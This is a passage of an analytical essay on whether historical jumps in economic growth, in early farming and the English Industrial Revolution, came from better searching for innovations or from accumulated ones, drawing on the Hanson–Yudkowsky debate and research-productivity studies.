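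Newer studies confirm how much the surroundings mattered. Maize spread to the Mexican highlands about 6,000 years ago, during one of the wettest periods of the last 10,000 years, according to a study of some 200 deer and rabbit bones that Guarino describes. There it crossed with a hardier wild relative and gave rise to almost all modern maize. The University of Copenhagen's *New study maps where wheat, barley and rye grew* (2026) reports that the wild ancestors of wheat, barley and rye probably covered much less of the Middle East 12,000 years ago than scholars had thought, so fewer people could have experimented with them.

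In Yudkowsky's terms, a better climate improves the slope of the search, not its efficiency. That counts against better searching as an explanation. It also counts against pure accumulation, because the final trigger, the climate, came from outside the economy.

### Farming did not pay at first

In 2011 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated how many calories farming and foraging yielded per hour of work. He counted the work of storing and processing food as well as growing it, and allowed for the long wait before a harvest and the risk of relying on a few crops. His figures are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that the first farmers were more productive than foragers. They should have been more productive if knowledge about plants had built up until farming became the better way to make a living.

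Barbier (2012), in *The Agricultural Transition (from 10,000 BC to 3000 BC)*, likewise cites studies in which foragers need only a few hours a day to get enough to eat, even in poor surroundings. Such figures need some caution, since Spengler and colleagues say that Marshall Sahlins, the anthropologist who made the idea of the easy forager life famous, exaggerated his data. But skeletons show that early farmers were shorter than the foragers before them, which also suggests that farming did not make people better off.

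Bowles thinks farming may have spread because farmers had more children and could win fights. An acre of grain feeds many more people than an acre of hunting ground, even if each person works harder for the food. Yudkowsky therefore seems right, in his third step, about the result of farming, which was many more people living no better than before.

It is less convincing as an explanation of why growth sped up. By 5000 BC, Hanson's shift to faster growth was nearly half complete, but in the figures he used, the population was only about 5 million, a quarter more than in 10,000 BC. The extra minds came afterwards, so they may have helped to keep growth going but can't have started it.

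The spread of farming could have produced most of the early growth by itself. If farmed land supports a hundred times as many people as hunting land, and farming takes 5,000 years to reach all suitable land, population grows by an average of 0.09% a year during that time. Hanson's rate for the farming era is 0.08%. In principle, several thousand years of faster growth need not involve any new inventions after the first farms. Farmers did invent a great deal, including ploughs and irrigation, and the spread of farming can't account for the whole era up to 1700. But the jump in population growth around 5000 BC is poor evidence that people had begun to find innovations faster.

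### Finding innovations or spreading them?

In his 2022 post, Hanson moved closer to Yudkowsky's view by attributing all four jumps to "meta-innovation", meaning changes in how people or other living things try out new methods and pass on the better ones. He thinks the changes that mattered were in how methods spread. Natural selection spreads useful genes through reproduction, and culture spreads useful behaviour through imitation. For farming, he suggests that denser, more settled populations joined separate local networks of travel, trade and conquest into one.

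Part of this agreement is a matter of definition. Hanson credits every lasting rise in the rate of innovation to meta-innovation, and he judges that rate by growth. A lasting jump in growth therefore counts as a sign of meta-innovation, even if its real cause was a better climate or more land under crops. One of his readers also doubted that spreading innovations can be separated from finding them, because people who copy something often change it slightly and sometimes improve it.

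The proposal about networks is more useful because archaeologists can test it, but the evidence from early farming so far gives it little support. Maize took about 3,000 years to spread from the lowlands of Mexico to the highlands. Foragers in the Low Countries combined farming with hunting and gathering for 2,000 years after they first encountered farming. If better connections explain the growth of the farming era, they must have formed long after people planted the first fields.

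## Did the Industrial Revolution raise the rate of innovation?

The shift to industry left far better records than the shift to farming. English wage and population figures go back to the thirteenth century, and English patents to the seventeenth. We can use these records to ask, at least roughly, whether the whole economy found more new methods, whether each person found more, and whether each attempt became more likely to succeed.

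### When did English productivity begin to grow?

Productivity is the output people get from a given amount of land, labour and equipment. It rises when methods improve, though better laws or more trade can also raise it. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) inferred English productivity between 1250 and 1870 mainly from wages and population.

In a Malthusian economy, wages fall as population grows and rise as it shrinks, following a single curve as long as production methods stay the same. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If methods had improved much between those dates, the same number of workers would have earned more in 1630. During the seventeenth century England left this curve, and its population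 grew without the fall in wages that had accompanied earlier growth.

The Black Death of 1348 reveals the slope of the curve, because it changed the number of workers far more than anything else. Between the 1340s and the 1360s, wages rose by about 0.7% for each 1% fall in population. In the simplest version of the method,

productivity growth = wage growth + 0.7 × population growth

If population grows by 10% while wages stay level, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

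Bouscasse and colleagues then refined the method by adding capital, such as buildings and machines, and by letting land matter less after 1760, when coal began to replace fields and forests as a source of energy.

| Version | Growth per decade before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

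The published growth estimates fell as the model improved. The first abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% per decade between 1600 and 1810. A March 2023 draft lowered this to 3%, followed by 6% after 1810, and the version published in 2025 has 2% and 5% for the same periods. All three date the start of growth to about 1600, but that date is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60%, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73%.

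The estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 is consistent with slow, steady innovation throughout the Middle Ages. World population grew by about 0.6% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which by the formula above required productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade. Growth that slow is within the English estimate's margin of error.

Economic historians who worked from output figures also found slow growth during the Industrial Revolution. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley put productivity growth at 0.1% a year from 1760 to 1801, 0.35% from 1801 to 1831 and 0.8% from 1831 to 1860. Earlier scholars had found much faster growth in the early nineteenth century, partly because they gave too much weight to cotton. Crafts and Harley thought advances were concentrated in a few industries, such as cotton and iron, which were too small to speed up growth in the whole economy until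 the middle of the nineteenth century. Their figures for 1801 to 1860 average just under 0.6% a year, close to the 5% per decade that Bouscasse and colleagues found with a different method.

Antràs and Voth (2003), in *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution*, checked the slow-growth view with a third method. If a country gets more output from the same inputs, somebody receives the extra, so wages, rents and returns on capital must rise on average. These also rose slowly, accelerating modestly after 1800. The economic historian Peter Temin objected that if only cotton and iron had advanced, Britain should have begun to import most other manufactures, but it kept exporting them. Crafts later revised the estimates to allow for the large number of people who already worked in industry by the mid-eighteenth century. The revised estimates showed somewhat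 faster growth in industrial productivity, but the overall picture stayed much the same.

### More inventions or more inventors?

Patent counts suggest a much larger increase. According to Economics Observatory, England granted about seven patents a year until the 1750s and about 500 a year by the 1840s, a seventyfold rise. England's population roughly tripled between 1740 and 1860, from 6 million to almost 20 million, so patents per person rose more than twentyfold.

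Some of that rise must have come from inventors patenting more of their inventions. The early patent system was complicated, and inventors often did without it. The spinning mule, one of the most important machines of the age, had no patent. Still, *The Revolution of Ideas* (Sullivan 1990) found that patenting increased soon after 1760 even in industries not known for new technology. That suggests a cause that affected the whole economy, and fits poorly with the idea that only cotton and iron were advancing.

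A raw count also gives a steam engine and a useless gadget the same weight. In *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021) therefore scored all 13,070 English patents granted between 1700 and 1850. They combined three measures: how often the engineering and legal literature of the time mentioned the patent, how many modern reference books list it, and how many biographical works include the inventor. James Watt's patent for the separate condenser, which greatly reduced the fuel that steam engines needed, scored highest. His patent for improved furnaces scored fairly average.

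Nuvolari and colleagues used the scores to test a distinction the economic historian Joel Mokyr drew in 1990 between macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without a clear precedent, and microinventions, which are small improvements. They found that microinventions clustered in time, usually after a breakthrough, but macroinventions did not. In a typical case, Edmund Cartwright's original power loom worked, but its defects limited its use until Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts improved it.

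This looks like one of Yudkowsky's cascades, which could produce a surge of patents even if nobody had become better at inventing. It also helps explain why productivity lagged behind invention, since a macroinvention raised output only after many people had refined it. Macroinventions did not cluster, but their rate could still have risen, because a gradual rise would not look like a cluster.

Productivity data lead to a different conclusion than patents about how inventive each person was. In the preferred version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, productivity growth rose two and a half times after 1810, while the population that might produce inventors roughly tripled. Each person therefore contributed no more than before, and Kremer's model of equally inventive people could explain the whole acceleration. In the version that holds land's role in production constant, however, productivity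 growth rose more than fivefold, so the contribution per person increased. The versions differ in how they treat coal and steam, which made land less of a bottleneck. The preferred version counts this as a change in the structure of production, while the other counts it as productivity growth. Because the steam engine was an innovation, the lower figure understates what inventors achieved.

The break around 1600 is harder to attribute to population size. England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, and they earned about the same, but productivity stayed flat after 1300 and grew after 1630. The comparison is imperfect because plague had reduced the population for much of the time in between, and English people could also use ideas from abroad. Still, it suggests that something other than population size had changed.

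### Energy, wages, skills and ideas

Historians have proposed many causes of the Industrial Revolution. The table lists five and what each would have meant in the valley of farmers who try out new methods.

| Explanation | What changed | Effect in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Wrigley | Coal replaced energy that needed land | The same finds support more growth |
| Allen | Labour-saving machines became profitable | Each farmer makes more trials |
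| Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda | Many craftsmen could build precise machines | More trials succeed |
| Clark | People slowly became more patient and hard-working | Each farmer makes more trials |
| Mokyr | People learned why methods worked | More trials succeed |

Tony Wrigley, a historian of population, stressed that before coal nearly all energy came from the land, as fodder for horses, bread for workers and wood for fires. Energy use in England and Wales rose nearly elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, but without coal it would have risen only 1.7-fold.

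Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 before industrialization to 0.29 in 1860. As in Kremer's model, dividing productivity growth by that weight gives the population growth that keeps wages level in the long run. Productivity growth of 2% per decade could therefore support population growth of 3.7% per decade before industrialization and 6.9% in 1860. The economy could grow almost twice as fast through the accumulation of innovations, with no increase in the rate of innovation.

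Coal alone can't explain the timing, however. It already supplied half of all energy in 1700, more than a century before productivity growth accelerated. Before coal could drive a factory, somebody had to invent a good way of turning heat into motion, so Wrigley's account is incomplete without an explanation of where the engines came from.

The economic historian Robert Allen explains the macroinventions of the Industrial Revolution by prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that used fuel to save labour was profitable in Britain when it would have lost money elsewhere. Developing such a machine took years of expensive experiments, which few people would have financed without the prospect of a return. In this account, inventors had better reasons to try than before but were no cleverer. Nuvolari and colleagues found some support for Allen's explanation, since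 macroinventions tended to save labour. They found less support for his idea that outsiders to a trade made the radical breakthroughs, because professional engineers made most of them.

A comparison of English counties seems to contradict Allen's argument from high wages. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) finds that industry grew between the 1760s and the 1830s where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Banks, literacy and closeness to coal made little difference. This is a serious problem for any simple version of the high-wage argument, but it does not quite refute Allen, because he was comparing Britain with other countries. An inventor could respond to high British wages and then build the factory where British wages were lowest.

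In *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022), Kelly and colleagues trace much of Britain's success to two groups of craftsmen, its watchmakers and its unusually large number of instrument makers, who had trained to make tools for navigation and surveying. These craftsmen could turn an interesting idea into a working machine. In an earlier study of 759 mechanics and engineers, *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (2011), Meisenzahl and Mokyr argued that such people made the small improvements without which the great inventions would have earned little. Mokyr credits British apprenticeship with producing these skilled workers.

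If a machine fails because nobody can cut its gears accurately, better craftsmen raise the share of trials that succeed, even if they have no new way of finding ideas. Craftsmen had built up these skills over generations of making clocks and compasses, so this explanation involves accumulation as well as better searching.

It is also possible that industry created the skills. An analysis by the economics site VoxEU found that the spread of steam engines did not improve primary schooling but encouraged training in the skills that industry used. The county comparison partly avoids this problem because it uses the number of craftsmen in the late eighteenth century to explain textile employment in 1831. But some textile districts were already growing by the earlier period, and that growth could have attracted or trained the craftsmen.

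Clark doubts that there was a single break. He argues that English productivity growth fluctuated irregularly from 1200 onward, so that one could defend 1600, 1800 or even 1860 as the start of the modern economy. In his view the years from 1760 to 1860 were "a blip, an accident", on top of a much longer rise in knowledge. He thinks a slow change in people lay behind that rise. Rich men in preindustrial England left twice as many surviving children as the poorest, and their habits may have spread with their descendants, by upbringing or by inheritance. Interest rates and murder rates fell, while working hours and literacy rose.

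A slow change in people should have led to a slow rise in productivity, but Bouscasse and colleagues find no rise during the 350 years before 1600. Clark could answer that knowledge grew all along and that accidents of trade and resources hid its effects. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test. His later productivity series doesn't support the theory either, since it shows England no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500.

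Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has the explanation closest to Yudkowsky's. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. For most of history, people knew how to do many things but rarely knew why they worked. A brewer or a smith could find a good method, but had little idea what to try next without knowing why it worked, so improvement soon stopped. From the eighteenth century onward, each kind of knowledge increasingly helped people gain the other. Engineers built steam engines before anyone understood heat properly, attempts to explain the engines led to a science of heat, and engineers then used that science to design better engines. This changed how people searched for improvements, because people who know why a method works can skip many trials that are bound to fail.

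However, early inventors seem to have used little science. Nuvolari and colleagues cite two studies of their lives. Zorina Khan examined 439 British inventors active between 1750 and 1930 and concluded that scientific training and formal education were not critical until at least the second half of the nineteenth century. Allen studied 79 inventors and found only a weak and irregular connection with the scientific culture of the time. Science may have reached workshops indirectly through instrument makers. Even so, the evidence that Mokyr's feedback sustained growth after 1850 is much stronger than the evidence that it started that growth.

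This distinction matters because growth had started and faded before. Historians have identified long periods of prosperity in ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic world and the Netherlands. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth of only 3% per decade would eventually double wages, because population responds so slowly. English growth between 1600 and 1800 was slower than that and might have looked like another such episode had it ended, but it sped up afterwards, which set England apart.

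### Hanson's networks of specialists

Hanson's own explanation is the network of specialists, an idea he drew from Price's counts. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, he adds that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful, and that such networks could not form until the farming economy was large and dense enough.

Population size would matter to innovation because specialists need enough people to support them and other specialists to learn from. A village can't support someone who thinks only about lenses, but a country with fifty lens makers, a postal service and cheap printing lets them learn from each other. England was changing in this direction well before the factories. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, and the price of books fell sharply after printing with movable type spread across Europe.

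Hanson's numerical evidence is Price's finding that the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years from about 1750. In the century before that, journals and scientific societies had doubled roughly every 30 years. Hanson notes that many activities grow faster than the economy for a while, but almost all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, he thinks, one of them reshapes the economy so thoroughly that overall growth speeds up to match.

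*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) provides a check using newer data. It combines four databases and tracks the total number of papers published up to each year. The table compares its results with the growth rate of world product in Hanson's preferred model at the middle of each period.

| Period | Years for papers to double | Years for world product to double |
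|---|---|---|
| 1675 to 1809 | 24.5 | 103 |
| 1815 to 1881 | 12.6 | 42 |
| 1881 to 1952 | 18.7 | 24 |
| Since 1952 | 14.0 | 15 |

Papers took about 25 years to double for most of the eighteenth century, and their growth has sped up and slowed down since, so Price's steady 15-year doubling time is wrong. But the evidence fits Hanson's broader point fairly well. Papers grew about four times as fast as the economy in the eighteenth century. Over the next two hundred years, the economy's growth rate rose to nearly match that of papers, while the growth of science showed no lasting slowdown. This is what should happen in the rare case Hanson describes.

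The early figures are shaky, though. For the physical and technical sciences, the estimated growth rate rises from 3.3% a year before 1793 to 22.8% between 1793 and 1810, and Bornmann and colleagues don't explain why. An earlier study, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), used the works that later authors cite and found growth of less than 1% a year in the first of its three phases. At that rate the literature would have taken at least 70 years to double, hardly faster than the economy.

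Rapid growth alone is also not enough to identify science as the cause, because of a selection effect. Anything that starts small and ends up important must have grown faster than the economy in the meantime, and that would include newspapers, canals and insurance companies.

The scientific literature grew because there were more scientists, at least in the twentieth century, so its growth doesn't show that researchers were searching better either. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. Adjusted for shared authorship, the number of papers per scientist had not risen, and in most cases it had fallen.

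The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, some two generations after English productivity probably began to grow. The network that Price counted therefore came too late to have started growth around 1600, though letters and printed books already linked specialists, so a looser network may have existed by then. Price's network could more plausibly explain the acceleration after 1810, when the literature had been growing for well over a century.

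### Is a network accumulation or better search?

Suppose the valley's 1,000 farmers, who find five useful methods a year, live in ten villages of 100 and never meet anyone from another village. Each village gets only the methods its own people find, an average of one every two years. Then a road connects the villages, and everyone hears of every new method.

| | Methods found in the valley per year | New methods each village can use per year |
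|---|---|---|
| Separate villages | 5 | 0.5 |
| Connected villages | 5 | 5 |

With the road, each village improves ten times as fast, even though farmers don't try new methods more often or choose them more wisely. The rate of innovation has risen tenfold if we count the methods people can use, but it hasn't changed if we count discoveries. If the separate villages had kept rediscovering the same things, the road would increase discoveries too, because farmers could stop repeating trials that others had already made.

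Hanson's network of specialists both depended on accumulated innovations and improved the search for new ones. Specialists could find one another only after the economy had printing, better ships and farms productive enough to feed city dwellers. Each discovery then reached more people who could build on it, and specialists could learn from others what had already failed. Yudkowsky, who puts science and professional specialisation in his metaknowledge level, could accept nearly all of this, but he and Hanson would still disagree about whether the accumulation or the better search deserves more credit.

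The weak point in Hanson's explanation is that he does not say how large or dense an economy has to be to cross the threshold. Song China had big cities, printed books and many scholars, yet it did not industrialize. If density made the difference, historians should find that far more specialists were in regular contact in England around 1700 than in China six centuries earlier. If the numbers are similar, the difference must lie in what the specialists did with their contacts, which would favor Mokyr's explanation over Hanson's.

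## Can growth figures tell faster search from accumulated innovation?

Even England's centuries of wage and patent records leave it unclear whether people got better at searching for innovations or simply had more to build on. More accurate output figures would not settle the question because, as Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Observing Optimization*, a series of growth modes is "a pure phenomenology, not itself a causal model". Hanson's curves describe how fast output grew in each period, but not whether any innovation changed the speed at which people found the next ones.

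The search can also improve while output stays flat, as with the wolves that hunt better but are hungrier, and the improved weapons. Yudkowsky took a third example from a talk by either Warren Buffett or Charlie Munger. In some industries, a few million dollars of investment can cut production costs by 30%, but competitors invest too, and prices fall until customers get the whole gain. The investors end up with better machines but hardly any return. This example is weaker than the other two because customers benefit.

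Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed to connect them to other data. Without that, Hanson could not see how anyone could have much confidence in them. Yudkowsky answered that forecasting the doubling time of the next growth mode requires a close fit to data, but answering a coarse yes-or-no question requires much less. He added that he might have to discard his own theory if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data well.

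### Three countries with the same growth curve

Economists often split the growth of technology into two factors:

growth of technology = research effort × research productivity

Research effort is the number of people searching for better methods. Research productivity is the percentage growth each of them produces in a year. The equation is true by definition, because economists calculate research productivity by dividing growth by effort.

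Imagine three countries with constant populations and 1,000 researchers each. Every researcher raises technology by 0.0001% a year, so output grows by 0.1% a year. Growth then jumps to 3% a year in all three and stays there for a century.

In the first country, the number of researchers has risen to 30,000, and each achieves as much as before. The second still has 1,000, but each achieves thirty times as much because they have learned to run controlled experiments. In the third, research has not changed. People there have long known how to build water-powered workshops, in which a worker produces about 17 times as much as at home. A workshop is profitable only if enough customers can afford its goods, and slow growth has just made the country rich enough for that. After 50 years, about a fifth of the workers have moved into workshops, and after 100 years, all of them have.

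| | Researchers | Growth each adds per year | Growth from new finds | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries, before | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| More researchers | 30,000 | 0.0001% | 3% | 3% |
| Better researchers | 1,000 | 0.003% | 3% | 3% |
| A known method comes into use | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3% |

Output figures alone can't distinguish the three countries, because all three have the same curve. Counting researchers identifies the first country but can't separate the other two. In both, 3% growth divided by 1,000 researchers is 0.003% per researcher, so the third country's researchers also seem brilliant, although they are doing what they always did. Research productivity calculated this way is a residual, so it includes anything that raises growth without adding researchers.

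The third country's growth falls back to 0.1% once everyone works in a workshop. That drop would identify the country, but only after a century. In Hansen and Prescott's model of farms and factories, growth would never fall back, because the factory method also keeps improving faster than the farming one.

The two factors can also move in opposite directions. If effort rises 900-fold and each researcher achieves a thirtieth as much as before, growth again rises thirtyfold. If effort rises only thirtyfold with the same drop in achievement per researcher, growth doesn't change.

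### Steady growth from ever more researchers

Something like that last case has happened in recent decades, for which economists can estimate both factors. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated them for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy as a whole in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* As Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, they measured effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

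They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Asterisk magazine article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes their conclusion but summarises their results for crops and for research effort in the whole economy.

| | Research effort | Growth | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971 to 2014 | 18 times as high | Steady at 35% a year | One eighteenth |
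| US crop yields, 1969 to 2009 | 6 to 24 times as high | Steady at about 1.5% a year | Between a sixth and a twenty-fourth |
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | About 20 times as high | About half as fast | One forty-first |

An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is growth of 6.7% a year. Since chips improved at a constant rate, research productivity must have fallen at the same 6.7% a year, halving about every ten years. The steady curve of Moore's Law alone does not reveal this decline.

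The regularity may even have been deliberate. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel could have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, while the underlying problem became harder or easier at an irregular pace. In that case, the expected growth rate determined the research effort, and the smooth curve reflects management decisions.

The decline in research productivity has exceptions. Clancy notes that for long periods, constant research effort produced constant growth in cotton and wheat yields. A study of German and Chinese firms found falling research productivity in both countries, with a steeper fall in China, but results for Japanese industries were mixed.

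Constant growth within a mode is therefore no evidence that the search for innovations stayed the same. In the figures Hanson used, population rose 144-fold between 5000 BC and 1750. If growth stayed at one constant rate throughout, as it does within his farming mode, and everyone searched as much as before, then each person's contribution to percentage growth must have fallen 144-fold. Perhaps good ideas became scarcer, or distant villages kept rediscovering the same things.

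The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* objects that nobody should expect research productivity to stay constant. It cites a calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander that if American growth since 1930 had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would now be 50% a year, and the average income would be $50 million. As far as anyone knows, research productivity was already falling in the early twentieth century, when growth was fast. The article accepts the measurements and disputes only that they explain stagnation. If it is right, something had to outweigh a persistent decline in research productivity whenever growth sped up in the past.

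### What counts as one idea?

Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises technology by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that an idea might instead add a fixed number of transistors to a chip. The number added each year was more than a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. By this measure, each researcher became about 64,000 times as productive, whereas Bloom and colleagues' assumption gives an 18-fold fall in productivity from the same data.

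In their reply, which Guzey and colleagues print, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit, so they ask how much effort it takes to sustain exponential growth. They find that it takes more and more. This is a good defence of their finding, but it narrows what the finding means. In Yudkowsky's terms, research productivity depends on both how efficiently people search and how many good possibilities lie nearby. A chip engineer in 2014 had simulation software that nobody had in 1971 and probably searched far better, but the next step had become much harder. So even perfect figures for effort and productivity would not show whether search had improved.

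The measurements also depend on how research effort is counted. When Bloom and colleagues leave out research unrelated to semiconductors, the rise in chip effort shrinks from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that a few more assumptions, for example that the most talented engineers moved into software, could eliminate the rise, though they find that implausible. Clancy tests such arguments on corn. For corn research to have stayed equally productive, the share aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%.

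Bloom and colleagues measure technology in the whole economy by total factor productivity, the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital. Guzey and colleagues observe that this fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The fall did not mean that Americans had lost knowledge of how to make things. Total factor productivity also falls in recessions, and averaging over several decades reduces this problem but does not remove it.

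Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reviewed methods for estimating how research turns into progress in *Estimating Idea Production*. They report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. One reason is that useful ideas come from unexpected places. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study, but electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs came from so many kinds of research that they could not count the researchers.

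The chess program Stockfish illustrates the same difficulty. Between 2013 and 2024, its programmers kept reducing the computing power it needed to play at a given strength, with a sudden drop in 2020, when they added neural networks. If we count only Stockfish's own programmers, their productivity rose sharply that year. But others had already developed the technique for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so Stockfish's programmers were putting a known method to use, as in the third imaginary country.

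### Ideas that don't turn into growth

The residual can also make researchers look worse than they are. If they find as many good methods as ever but fewer people adopt them, growth per researcher falls. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore split research productivity in two:

growth = research effort × ideas per unit of effort × growth per idea

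One study used patents to count ideas and linked them to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. As Bloom and colleagues would expect, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per research dollar rose. A firm that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 40% more by 2016. Patents remained as closely linked to a firm's growth as before, but the part of growth that patents don't explain declined.

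To check whether firms had simply begun to patent more trivial things, Fort and colleagues counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. These rose too. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that many ideas are never patented, and those may be the ones running out. The result also depends on which firms are counted, because patents per research dollar fell among publicly listed companies.

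If ideas are still plentiful, something must be keeping them from raising output. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas, as the villages in the last section's valley would if the road between them fell into disrepair. Asterisk's explanation is that the most productive firms no longer win customers from the others. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers a third possibility for American manufacturing. Between 1976 and 2018, research became better at raising a firm's productivity, but new ideas also made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. This resembles Yudkowsky's wolves, where much of the improvement consists of one kind replacing another.

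*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that critics have attacked the rival explanations too, and that at least five measures of research productivity do not move together. There is strong evidence that growth now takes far more researchers, but much weaker evidence that this is because ideas are scarce. Economists still can't agree about the last fifty years, even with access to census records, so growth rates alone can hardly settle what happened in 5000 BC.

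### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from this lack of evidence. Hanson favoured what psychologists call the outside view, predicting an event from how similar events turned out. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering when they finished last year than by planning this year's trips in detail. The detailed plan is the inside view, and it tends to be too optimistic. So Hanson compared any future change of growth mode with the earlier ones, and described them all in terms that economists had already tested on familiar cases.

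Yudkowsky based his counterargument on the work of the economist Robert Lucas. The Phillips curve, drawn from years when the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation, described a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists should predict a new policy's effects from things the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

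Yudkowsky thinks growth curves can fail in the same way. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's Law continued unchanged past the point where a cheap computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that such machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got cause and effect backwards, because the pace of the trend depends on the engineers.

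He called his own approach a weak inside view, meaning that he examined the causes beneath a trend but drew only loose, qualitative conclusions from them. He admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error. But he thought the outside view had a worse problem, because everyone who uses it picks a different set of similar events. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and a commenter on a web forum chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

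The Lucas critique applies to research productivity as well as to growth rates, since an 18-fold fall hardly makes it a stable quantity. Jones's equation for new ideas, in the form that Erdil and colleagues use, may come closer:

growth of technology = *θ* × effort^*λ* ÷ technology^*β*

Here *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* measures how quickly progress gets harder. When technology and effort both grow at steady rates, technology's growth rate divided by effort's equals *λ* ÷ *β*. For chips, that is 35% divided by 6.7%, or about five. If effort then rose in proportion to technology, growth would follow the hyperbolic equation with *B* = *λ* − *β*. Because *λ* is about five times *β* for chips, *B* would be above zero, and growth would accelerate even though progress keeps getting harder.

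The American economy gives the opposite result. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort must grow by 5.3% a year, doubling every 13 years, to keep growth constant. Income per person grows by about 2% a year, so the ratio is below 0.4, and the same feedback would fade. An inside view therefore also requires choosing between cases, much like the choice Yudkowsky complains about.

The outside view can predict the next event in a series without explaining why the earlier ones happened, so it can't show whether past growth came from accumulation or better searching. Hanson also needed a causal theory to explain farming and industry, so he turned to thresholds and networks of specialists.

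### What would separate the explanations?

The three imaginary countries differ in ways that records other than output could reveal.

| | More searchers | Better search | A known method comes into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People searching | Many more | About as many | About as many |
| Useful finds per searcher | Unchanged | More | Unchanged |
| Methods behind the growth | New | New | Known long before |
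| First regions to speed up | The most populous | Those where the new way of searching began | Those that reached the threshold first |

The number of people searching for innovations is the most useful thing to count, because a large enough rise would fully explain faster growth without any improvement in how they searched. The count has to be independent of growth, which rules out Jones's estimate of inventors' share of output. Guild registers, patents and biographies could provide a rough count for Europe since the late Middle Ages. We have nothing similar for the first farmers, because everyone who sowed a field was a potential innovator and nobody recorded what they tried.

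Historians could help identify the third case by checking when people first knew of the methods that added most to output in a century of fast growth. They could also measure how long new methods took to spread from one region to another. If that time fell sharply just before growth sped up, it would support Hanson's idea that better connections mattered most, even if people were inventing no more than before.

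Timing can rule out causes that came too late, as it does for writing in Mesopotamia and scientific journals in England. It is much less useful for confirming a cause, because a new way of searching may take generations to affect output. Anyone who proposes such a cause should say in advance how long the delay could be.

Comparing separate regions provides several tests instead of one. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions suggests that population size mattered over ten thousand years, but size alone poorly explains why industry began in England, which had a small fraction of China's population. However, England could draw on ideas from the rest of Europe, so the fair comparison may be between Europe and China, whose populations were much closer in size.

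New ways of searching also tend to reach rich and well-connected places first, so the growth that follows may have other causes. A better test needs a practice that arrived for reasons unrelated to a place's wealth or connections. After France outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, skilled craftsmen fled to towns across northern Europe, often wherever a ruler would take them in. If output in those towns rose once and then levelled off, the refugees had probably brought better methods, but if it kept growing faster for generations, they may have brought a better way of finding new methods.

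## Does the record give reason to expect another, faster mode?

Hanson could forecast another growth mode without knowing what caused the earlier shifts. He assumed only that the next shift would resemble them in how much output grows beforehand and how much faster it grows afterwards. Each past shift is then one sample of what the next might be like.

### A doubling time of weeks

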